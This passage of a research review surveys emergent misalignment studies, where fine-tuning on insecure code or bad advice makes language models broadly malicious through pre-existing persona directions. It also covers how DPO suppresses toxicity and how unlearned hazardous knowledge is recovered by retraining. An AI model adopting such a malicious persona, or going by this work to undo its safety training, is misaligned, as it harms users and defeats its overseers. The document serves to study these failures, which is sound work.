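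| Their conclusion | The same circuit, made stronger | A new circuit, mostly from new connections |

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference. Prakash and colleagues found the same circuit after both. Wang and colleagues found that both methods changed connections more than components. They also saw this pattern in two larger models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

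The base model's starting ability is a more promising explanation. A model with 66% accuracy already has a working circuit to improve, whereas at 10% the circuit that the search finds mostly produces wrong answers. Wang and colleagues report that their circuits reproduced the base model's behaviour well, but when that behaviour is usually wrong, preserving the circuit would preserve the errors. The training data also give a reason to expect more change in Wang and colleagues' circuits. They trained directly on the task whose circuit they examined, whereas arithmetic training did not directly target how Llama-7B tracks boxes, so any change there was a side effect.

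These two explanations are hard to separate because both predict larger changes in the arithmetic study. An experiment could separate them by taking copies of one model from different stages of pretraining, when its arithmetic ability differed, and fine-tuning each on the same arithmetic data. If starting ability explains the difference, the amount of rewiring should fall as that ability rises. If the amount stayed the same, direct training on the task would be the better explanation.

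The disagreement is also partly about how to describe the change. The entity-tracking circuit grew from 72 heads to about 175, so counting additions as Wang and colleagues do would give a change of over 140%. Prakash and colleagues call it the same mechanism because the new heads do the same jobs as the old ones. Both descriptions are accurate, and we can't choose between them by counting heads.

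Even connections are too coarse a unit to show whether fine-tuning repurposes unused representations. An attention head in Llama-7B writes 128 numbers to the layer's output calculation, enough to carry many features, so a head could keep its role while fine-tuning repurposed one of the directions it writes. A new connection could also carry a feature that the base model had always computed but never passed to that component, as recruitment predicts. The rewiring that Wang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with recruitment, although it looks like new construction. Researchers could test this by identifying what the new connections carry and applying the erasure test that separates recruitment from copying.

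## Emergent misalignment and directions for character

In the erasure test, a researcher removes directions that the base model already had and checks whether a new behaviour disappears. Researchers have come closest to running this test in work on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. They have chosen a set of directions before training, removed them during and after training, and added them to the untouched model.

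### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as arguing that humans should be enslaved. Its answers were malicious 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

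The most informative control used almost the same insecure code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. The two datasets differ mainly in what the answers imply about their author, who is a teacher in the control and a careless or malicious programmer in the original. If a model already represents what kind of person is speaking, fine-tuning on the original dataset could shift that representation, which would affect the model's answers on every topic.

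The contrast between the two datasets doesn't appear in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0%. The first gradient step did, however, differ between the datasets in the expected direction. Most later work, including Nadaf's main experiments, instead uses bad medical, financial or sports advice, which produces stronger effects in small models.

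### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the representation inside GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle-layer activations, using text from its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and compared the features' activations before and after on 44 prompts. From the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, they picked the ten that changed the model's behaviour most when used for steering.

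The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Its activation also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

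Several of the other nine features track sarcasm, and they lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Character is evidently a set of directions here, and the training data affect which ones fine-tuning strengthens.

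Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers, without showing it examples of such answers, and it became broadly misaligned. Some of its written reasoning mentioned alternative characters, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. This is the same argument as in the 13-parameter experiment, with the same weakness.

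The steering result is stronger evidence. When the researchers added one of the dictionary's directions to the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, so its later layers must already have responded to that direction. A dictionary fixed in advance tends to make any change look like reuse, but that tendency can't explain this effect. Selection is still a concern, because the ten features are the most effective of 1,000.

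Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this in open instruction-tuned models. They chose features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery, and compared them with random features whose activation had also risen sharply. In the three models with this control, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Only a fifth of the chosen features produced any misalignment, but one in Gemma 3 27B, active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, raised it to 62%. Fine-tuning that model on bad advice raised it to 35% at most.

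A feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one that fine-tuning uses. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the feature that caused the most misalignment in the aligned model did not reliably reduce it in the fine-tuned models.

### A subspace fixed before training

Wang et al. and Vetter et al. chose their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before using any misaligned version.

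The model first writes a response under a neutral prompt. It then reads that response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. The response is identical both times, so any difference in the residual stream reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged these differences over the response, repeated the process with different descriptions, and kept the four main directions for each of four domains: code, medicine, finance and sport.

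The four subspaces overlap by an average of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. That is 657 times the random score, but the comparison is weak evidence because almost any contrast between prompts that stays the same across domains would produce shared directions. Subspaces for formal and casual style overlap even more, at 0.801. More usefully, the shared persona subspace is mostly separate from the style subspace, with an overlap of 0.182.

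Nadaf then intervened in several ways. The experiments differ in which weights were trained or how the outcome was measured, so each result needs its own control.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.5%, random subspace |
| Remove it from the weight gradients throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7%, no filter |
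| Remove it from the activations after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Rises by 1.6%, random subspace |
| Add it to the model that was never fine-tuned | Up to 45.4% misaligned | 0%, random vector |

Without any intervention, fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With the intervention, the rate was 0.0% across 83 different questions, and the answers became more coherent. In the model without this fine-tuning, misalignment rose steadily as more of the direction was added, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent.

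### What the projection removed

The removal during training also eliminated the model's narrow skill of giving bad advice in the trained domain. Nadaf had required the score for that skill to stay within 5 points, but it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that never learns to give bad medical advice, for example, has no narrow skill to generalise, so the absence of broad misalignment is less surprising than it appears from the table.

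This is partly because the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned also lowers it. But an adviser who is reckless in one domain is still a reckless character, so if the model needs the subspace to represent such a character, removing it would prevent both the narrow and the broad behaviour. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent any character at all.

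The random control is also weak. Eight random directions out of 5,120 contain on average only 0.16% of an activation's squared length, whereas directions taken from real differences between activations may contain much more. Removing the persona subspace could have disturbed the model far more than removing the random one. Nadaf did not run a better control, which would remove an unrelated subspace containing as much of the activation's squared length. The persona subspace also overlaps substantially with a direction for the model's assistant character. Removing that overlap first still gave a result of 0.0%, so general damage to the assistant is a less likely explanation.

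Removing the old subspace after training is closest to the erasure test. It reduced misalignment by about a third (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%), so some of the finished model's misalignment depends on directions that existed before training. The rest may depend on other directions, or the removal may have been incomplete, as in Jiang's single-direction deletions. Nadaf's results don't distinguish these possibilities.

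### Why blocking the weight updates did nothing

Removing a subspace from the activations prevents misalignment, but removing the same subspace from the weight gradients has no effect. The gradients for dormant units may explain this seemingly odd difference.

Suppose a layer adds Wh to the residual stream, and W already writes along a persona direction v when h contains the right signal. Filtering the gradient stops training from changing how W writes along v, but training can still change earlier layers so that h contains more of that signal. The layer then writes more along v. This is how training would activate unit 3 in the three-unit network.

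Two other results fit this explanation. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient that writes along the subspace, misalignment reached 11.5%, so writing directly along the subspace can produce some of the effect but is not necessary for it. In the published misaligned models, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the squared size of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce their misalignment.

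The comparison isn't exact because the filtered-gradient runs trained only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, while the activation runs trained seven kinds. Nadaf also didn't trace which earlier weights activate the subspace, so the explanation above is plausible but untested.

Blocking a direction in the activations doesn't always help either. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered models away from a persona direction while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering away from random directions didn't increase it.

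The difference probably arises because the two operations change the value along the direction in different ways. Projection sets it to zero, whatever the model does earlier. Steering away subtracts a fixed amount, say 3, and training can cancel that by raising the value by 3. If the subtraction then stops, the value is 3 too high. The opposite results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that a high value along the persona direction helps fine-tuning on bad advice.

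### Dormant in chat but used for characters

The persona subspace looks like unit 3 in the three-unit network. Its readout was in place before fine-tuning, but ordinary chat did not activate it. Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before fine-tuning, but adding the subspace was enough to produce them. For the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, fine-tuning apparently had to supply the readout.

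The subspace may be only partly dormant, though. It comes from a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, and an ordinary assistant is presumably near the cautious end. The subspace's overlap with the assistant direction also suggests this. So ordinary chat may well use these directions, with values that produce careful answers, and only the reckless end of the range may be unused. Nadaf didn't test the general capabilities of the model trained without the subspace, which might have shown what else the subspace does.

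The model uses even the reckless end of the direction on a wider set of inputs. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature activates on villains' dialogue, and a model that predicts stories, forums and film scripts has to detect when a villain is speaking. The same direction could then help it predict what the villain says next. "Never used" is therefore wrong. Fine-tuning seems to take a representation that the model used for other people's characters and apply it to the assistant. This extends the representation's old function more than it replaces it, so "repurposed" doesn't fit perfectly either.

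This account assumes that the directions come from pretraining. Nadaf's experiments can't show that, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through instruction tuning, which might have created or sharpened a contrast between good and bad assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues provide that evidence for another model in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They tried to extract a direction for evil from each of 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. Since a model that has only been pretrained doesn't follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do in various situations.

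A usable direction appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding it to the same checkpoint made the text more evil, so the model already had a way to turn it into output. Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. The method needs coherent text, so the representation may have formed even earlier.

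Moskvoretskii and colleagues also followed the later training stages and found that DPO weakened the evil direction's effect, while supervised fine-tuning did not. This suggests that alignment training mostly made an existing direction harder to activate or weakened its readout. The result was less clear in a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil directions from before the 13-trillion-token point in pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. Nobody has yet run Nadaf's extraction on the raw pretrained version of Qwen2.5-14B, which would test the assumption directly.

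Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one 32-billion-parameter model in the Qwen2.5 family and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added. The effect is small, but it would be hard to explain if each model's later training had created the direction separately.

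### Tracing the features to web pages

If pretraining taught models these characters, training on the relevant pages might bring the characters out again. Vetter and colleagues tested this with one million documents from an open collection of web text, a stand-in for the four models' undisclosed pretraining data. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation.

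The top documents for these features included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and ironic political posts. Some features responded more to a style of writing than to a subject. The feature behind the 62% result in Gemma 3 was most clearly associated with villains.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. Activation rose for 21 of the 23 features, but the models did not become reliably misaligned. Cleaning up the documents and pairing them with suitable user prompts made little difference. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

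Synthetic data worked better. GPT-4o-mini generated a new question and answer using each document as a seed. Training on 1,000 of these pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8% with few incoherent answers, including when the documents came from a different model's feature. Pairs seeded with random documents produced less misalignment, for example 4.0% against 10.4% in Gemma 3, so the content of the documents matters as well as the format.

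Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role. On their account, training on a story about a villain wouldn't lead the model to answer users as a villain, but training on an assistant's harmful answers would. This would explain why a feature's activation can rise without much change in behaviour. However, the models trained on web pages often stopped answering questions properly, which could have hidden any misalignment. Training on human-written questions and answers about the same themes would show whether the format or the machine-generated wording makes the difference. The ranking also can't show that the models first learned the features from these pages, since that would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining.

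### The same attention heads in three fine-tunes

Activations along a shared direction could still come from different components in each fine-tuned model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. They computed a misalignment direction for each version from pairs of good and bad answers. They copied one attention head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far the base model's activation turned towards that direction.

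They ranked 368 heads this way for each version. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three versions. Three random sets of five would almost never share even one head. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the base model's outputs while that version generated answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
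|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. The outputs of the three shared heads in one model could also partly replace those in another. Copying all three outputs together recovered an average of 59 to 119% of their original effect on a measure of preference for fixed bad answers, depending on the pair of models.

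Independent training runs therefore seem to use some of the same components, which would fit with the base model already having an easy way to produce this behaviour. But the tests used only nine prompts, and the good and bad answers that defined all three directions came from the medical model, which may make the rankings look more alike. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test what the three heads do in the base model, so the heads may have carried information about character before fine-tuning or done something else. As in other patching experiments, the change may also take effect in these heads even though fine-tuning made it elsewhere.

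### Recruitment depends on the training method

Fine-tuning doesn't always take this route. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned ones 0.3%. Models fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers around 22% of the time.

Their explanation is that adopting a bad character is a shortcut that reduces the training loss. A small LoRA update uses the shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Medical advice is closer to the persona, so even full fine-tuning uses the shortcut. As evidence, a prompt that made the insecure code unsurprising during training reduced misalignment in the LoRA model from 4.75% to zero, without preventing it from learning.

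They also report that LoRA moved the activations towards the persona direction and full fine-tuning moved them away. This contrast only partly held on an independent set of prompts, where every version of the instruction-tuned model moved away from the direction, including the LoRA versions, although full fine-tuning still moved it furthest. The two methods also used different learning rates. The evidence for the difference in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the geometric explanation, but it covers only this family of models.

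### A damaged ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, disagree that a switch of character is the main change. They propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanisms a model uses to tell characters apart. In the persona account, fine-tuning selects from an intact set of characters, whereas their proposal is closer to distortion of pretrained features.

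Four large models, including GPT-4o, answered a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose either end of the scale in 73% of answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The models also answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role.

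Much of this happened with harmless data too. A measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The relevant effect is the difference between the two, which is much smaller than the 75% drop. Loss of ability doesn't seem to explain it, because scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall.

For Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions the activations for 1,000 characters effectively spread over. They used the participation ratio,

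PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1 instead, the ratio is about 1.5. Moving every character towards evil by the same amount would leave it unchanged, so a fall requires some other change in the geometry.

In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point, and there was only one training run for each dataset, so this is weak evidence for a broad collapse. The models' behaviour is better evidence against a simple switch to an evil character. Most of the insecure-code models still rated care and fairness highly, whereas models told to play toxic characters rated them as unimportant.

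Costa and Vicente accept that both changes could happen together. The steering experiments suggest that misaligned answers don't require collapse, because adding a persona direction to an intact model produces them without any training. Collapse could still explain why fine-tuned models behave less consistently than a model playing a single villain would.

### Misalignment as overtraining

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code and had each complete 240 neutral sentences about topics such as trust and power. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code in both training runs. Rao and colleagues have also questioned how robust the phenomenon is.

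When misalignment did appear, it came after the models had learned most of the coding task. At the last checkpoint where the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code one, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this checkpoint was step 8 of 40.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that the large models often learn to write insecure code first and generalise to broader misalignment afterwards. This is a problem for the simplest persona account, in which a model learns the skill by adopting a malicious character, because misalignment should then appear along with the skill. However, the absence of statistically significant misalignment doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe, and a small early shift along a persona direction might not yet affect enough sentences to detect.

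By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping early could never prevent this while keeping 90% of what they had learned. Some of the test sentences concern safety and harm, so they overlap with the training task, but the result still agrees with Drake and Eberstadt's idea that data closer to the persona activate it more readily. Overtraining describes when misalignment appears in the coding models but doesn't explain what changes inside them. The extra training could be activating a persona direction.

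### Training against what the model believes

In a third account, emergent misalignment does not require harmful training content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the highest. The model had learned to give wrong answers, but it still assigned more probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

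They suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. To test this, they taught the model one false fact at a time, for 12 recent events, then used a probe to score true and false statements about each event. The gap between the scores measures how much of the original belief survived. All the models stated the false fact, but those that kept more of the original belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlying fact.

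The framing of the training data also affected how misaligned the model became. One dataset contained answers from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other contained answers from a model given a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. Training on the second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the trained model usually represented the false fact as true. The researchers projected both datasets onto eight persona vectors in the base model, including one for evil. Both datasets scored higher than truthful data on traits such as dishonesty, but about the same as each other, so the persona vectors did not predict which would cause more misalignment.

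This counts against persona vectors as a way to screen data, but less against the persona account. Someone who confidently states what they know to be false is a dishonest character, and after training on the wrong answers, the model's activations shifted towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The model's answers may look like lies because it still holds a belief that contradicts them. The control in which insecure code was requested for a security course fits both accounts, since a teacher who supplies flawed code on request is neither malicious nor lying.

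The evidence for the role of belief is also correlational. The two framings produced different wording, which a simple word-count classifier could detect, and the wording may have affected misalignment independently of belief.

Repeating the arithmetic experiment with Nadaf's projection would help distinguish the accounts. Researchers would extract a persona subspace from Qwen3.6-27B, remove it from the activations throughout training on the wrong answers, and then test the model on both arithmetic and the unrelated questions. Arithmetic can be scored objectively, so they could tell whether the model had learned the narrow task without relying on ratings of its alignment. If it learned the wrong answers but stayed aligned on the unrelated questions, the conflict with its beliefs would probably be acting through the persona directions. If it still became misaligned, that would suggest the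 conflict acts through something else.

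## Suppressed behaviours that later training brings back

Developers often fine-tune a model to remove a behaviour, such as insulting people or explaining how to make weapons. If fine-tuning only disconnects or deactivates whatever produced the behaviour, a little more training should bring it back. This form of recruitment is easier to study because the researcher knows the model once used the representation.

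A relearning test compares how fast a behaviour returns in a model that lost it with how fast a similar model learns it for the first time. If the first model is faster, some of the structure behind the behaviour probably survived. Jain and colleagues' reverse fine-tuning was such a test.

A slow return is much weaker evidence than a fast one about whether the feature behind a behaviour survived suppression. Suppose the behaviour needs a feature that takes 100 steps to build and a readout weight of 1, and that moving the weight by 1 takes 10 steps. A model without the feature, starting from a weight of 0, needs 110 steps to learn the behaviour. If suppression left the feature intact but pushed the weight to −1, relearning takes only 20. But if the feature takes just 5 steps to build, the model without it needs 15 steps, while the suppressed model still needs 20 even though its feature is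 intact.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules and was then fine-tuned on a version with half the rules deleted. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the longer the deleted rules took to return. At the bottom level, the fine-tuned network relearned the rules more slowly than a randomly initialised network, which learns them in very few steps.

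In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a pretrained robot-control model recovered forgotten tasks in under 10% of the steps it had first needed to learn them. A model without pretraining often needed as many steps as before, or more. This suggests that the pretrained model kept the skills, but its practice on other tasks in the meantime could also explain the fast recovery. A better control would be the same pretrained model trained only on those other tasks.

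### Toxicity after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, a raw pretrained model, less toxic. They wrote the output of each MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

The key vector kᵢ determines how active neuron i is, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. To find neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the base model's outputs were sensitive to that direction.

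DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons. Their key and value vectors, like the model's other weights, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in the residual stream, which changed the toxic neurons' input and made them less active.

The value vectors in those earlier layers had mostly moved opposite to the offset. This is because the activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative value instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.01 along the offset's direction, the neuron's output moves by +0.001 in that direction. Thousands of such changes can add up to a noticeable offset while barely changing each weight.

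On this account, DPO does the opposite of recruitment. It lowers the activation of a unit that was in use but leaves its readout in place, so the unit becomes dormant. To test this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity rose to 0.458, close to its level before DPO.

Multiplying a key kᵢ by ten makes its neuron about ten times as active wherever kᵢ·x is positive. It doesn't enlarge the region of activation space in which the neuron is active, as the paper claims, because it can't change the sign of kᵢ·x. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons' readouts still work, but not that these neurons had produced most of the original toxicity.

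### A balance across many neurons

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study co-authored by Lee, found that they had not. The researchers applied DPO to four pretrained models, then returned to each original model and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by making those neurons dormant, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

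| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model, toxic neurons changed | Original model, four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and only 2.5% in Gemma. (The GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers.)

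The last column tests the alternative account. Let w be the toxicity direction that a probe finds. Neuron i then contributes mᵢ(vᵢ·w) to toxicity, and this contribution can fall in four ways:

- A neuron that writes towards toxicity becomes less active.
- A neuron that writes towards toxicity has a slightly negative activation, which becomes more negative.
- A neuron that writes away from toxicity becomes more active.
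- A neuron that writes away from toxicity has a slightly negative activation, which moves closer to zero.

DPO changed between 52 and 58% of neurons in ways that reduced toxicity, and most of the rest in ways that increased it. Its overall effect is the small difference between the total reduction and the total increase.

The four groups cover every combination of signs, so they are a way to sort the neurons that moved the helpful way, not four separate mechanisms. The test also leaves out the neurons that moved the other way, which gives it an advantage over DPO and may explain why it beat DPO in two models. In a second, more convincing experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, using only the probe and the original model to choose the direction of each change. Toxicity fell at least as much as under DPO in all four models, but text quality got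 somewhat worse.

"Dormant" therefore describes only a small part of what DPO did, especially in the larger models. The pretrained structure is still there, but many small changes outweigh it, much as backgrounds outweighed birds in Kirichenko and colleagues' image classifiers. Either account would explain why preference training is easy to undo. The best evidence on how much training it takes to bring something back, however, comes from facts that models have supposedly forgotten.

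### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Unlearning is fine-tuning that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. One common method, RMU, disrupts the activations in some layers when the model reads text on the unwanted subject and preserves them for other text. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another method on hazardous knowledge, mainly in biology. Rephrasing the questions, or adding five examples to the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data, which couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, restored almost all of the original performance.

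*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal control for a relearning experiment as a model retrained without the forgotten data. Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, and without that control it is hard to say how fast relearning must be to suggest that the model never lost the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore designed a test that doesn't depend on speed.

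They start with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights should give no clue to the answer. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning procedure, this means that the mutual information is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and have the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. Any improvement on the 157 must come from information still in the weights. They report

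recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Most of the information had therefore survived, although the rate somewhat overstates how much, because guessing also earns points on multiple-choice questions. If the original model scored 80% and guessing gives 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the original margin over guessing.

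The researchers confirmed that the test can detect hidden facts by planting some in a model. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning never changed the first half, so the birthdays had to remain there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

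A failed recovery is less informative than a successful one, because retraining on some facts wouldn't expose the others if each were hidden in a different place. The method also can't test a general skill such as programming, because the parts of such a skill aren't independent.

Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods tend to leave knowledge recoverable or damage the model badly. In one of Deeb and Roger's experiments, RMU reduced accuracy on other subjects to 25%, yet retraining still recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

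### Planted facts are easier to erase

The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. When the model learned random birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning of all its layers, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all the birthday information.

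*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in two models that handle both images and text. During unlearning, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. The paper suggests that facts added by fine-tuning are less entangled with the model's existing knowledge.

The planted knowledge here is unusually easy to destroy, which is a further reason for caution about planted abilities. The concern about password-locked models was that their hidden abilities might be unusually easy to recover. In both cases, a result from a planted ability may not carry over to one that developed during pretraining.

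### Comparing unlearned models with models that never learned

Several groups have now run the missing control by removing a subject from the pretraining data and training a model from scratch. This comparison bears most directly on whether fine-tuning reuses structure from pretraining or learns new structure.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a model that had unlearned a subject through RMU with one whose pretraining data had been strictly filtered to exclude it. It retrained both on the subject until they predicted text about it as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data, which took 50 steps for the RMU model and 350 for the filtered one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) made a similar comparison with 1.8-billion-parameter models and three kinds of filter.

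| Study | What the filter did | Training needed, relative to the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Strict filter | 7.1 times |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Weak filter | 6.5 times |
| *Shaping capabilities* | Removed whole documents | 1.5 times |
| *Shaping capabilities* | Left tokens in the text but did not train on them | 3 times |
| *Shaping capabilities* | Removed individual tokens | 13 times |

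The unlearned model was faster in every comparison, so RMU had left something useful in it. The range from 1.5 to 13 probably reflects how much of the subject got past each filter. A filter that works on whole documents can miss a relevant passage in a document about something else, and a model trained on many such passages already knows some of the subject. The unlearned model's loss also fell steeply almost at once, as one would expect if training first undid the suppression, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

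General ability might also affect the speed of relearning, since a weaker model may learn everything more slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* checked this for its own method, which gathers the unwanted knowledge in particular weights so that it can be removed. The resulting model also needed 350 steps, but it was slightly worse at other subjects. The paper compared it with filtered models whose training had been stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. By the later stages, it was relearning at the same rate as a weakly filtered model, so some of its slowness may have come from its lower general ability.

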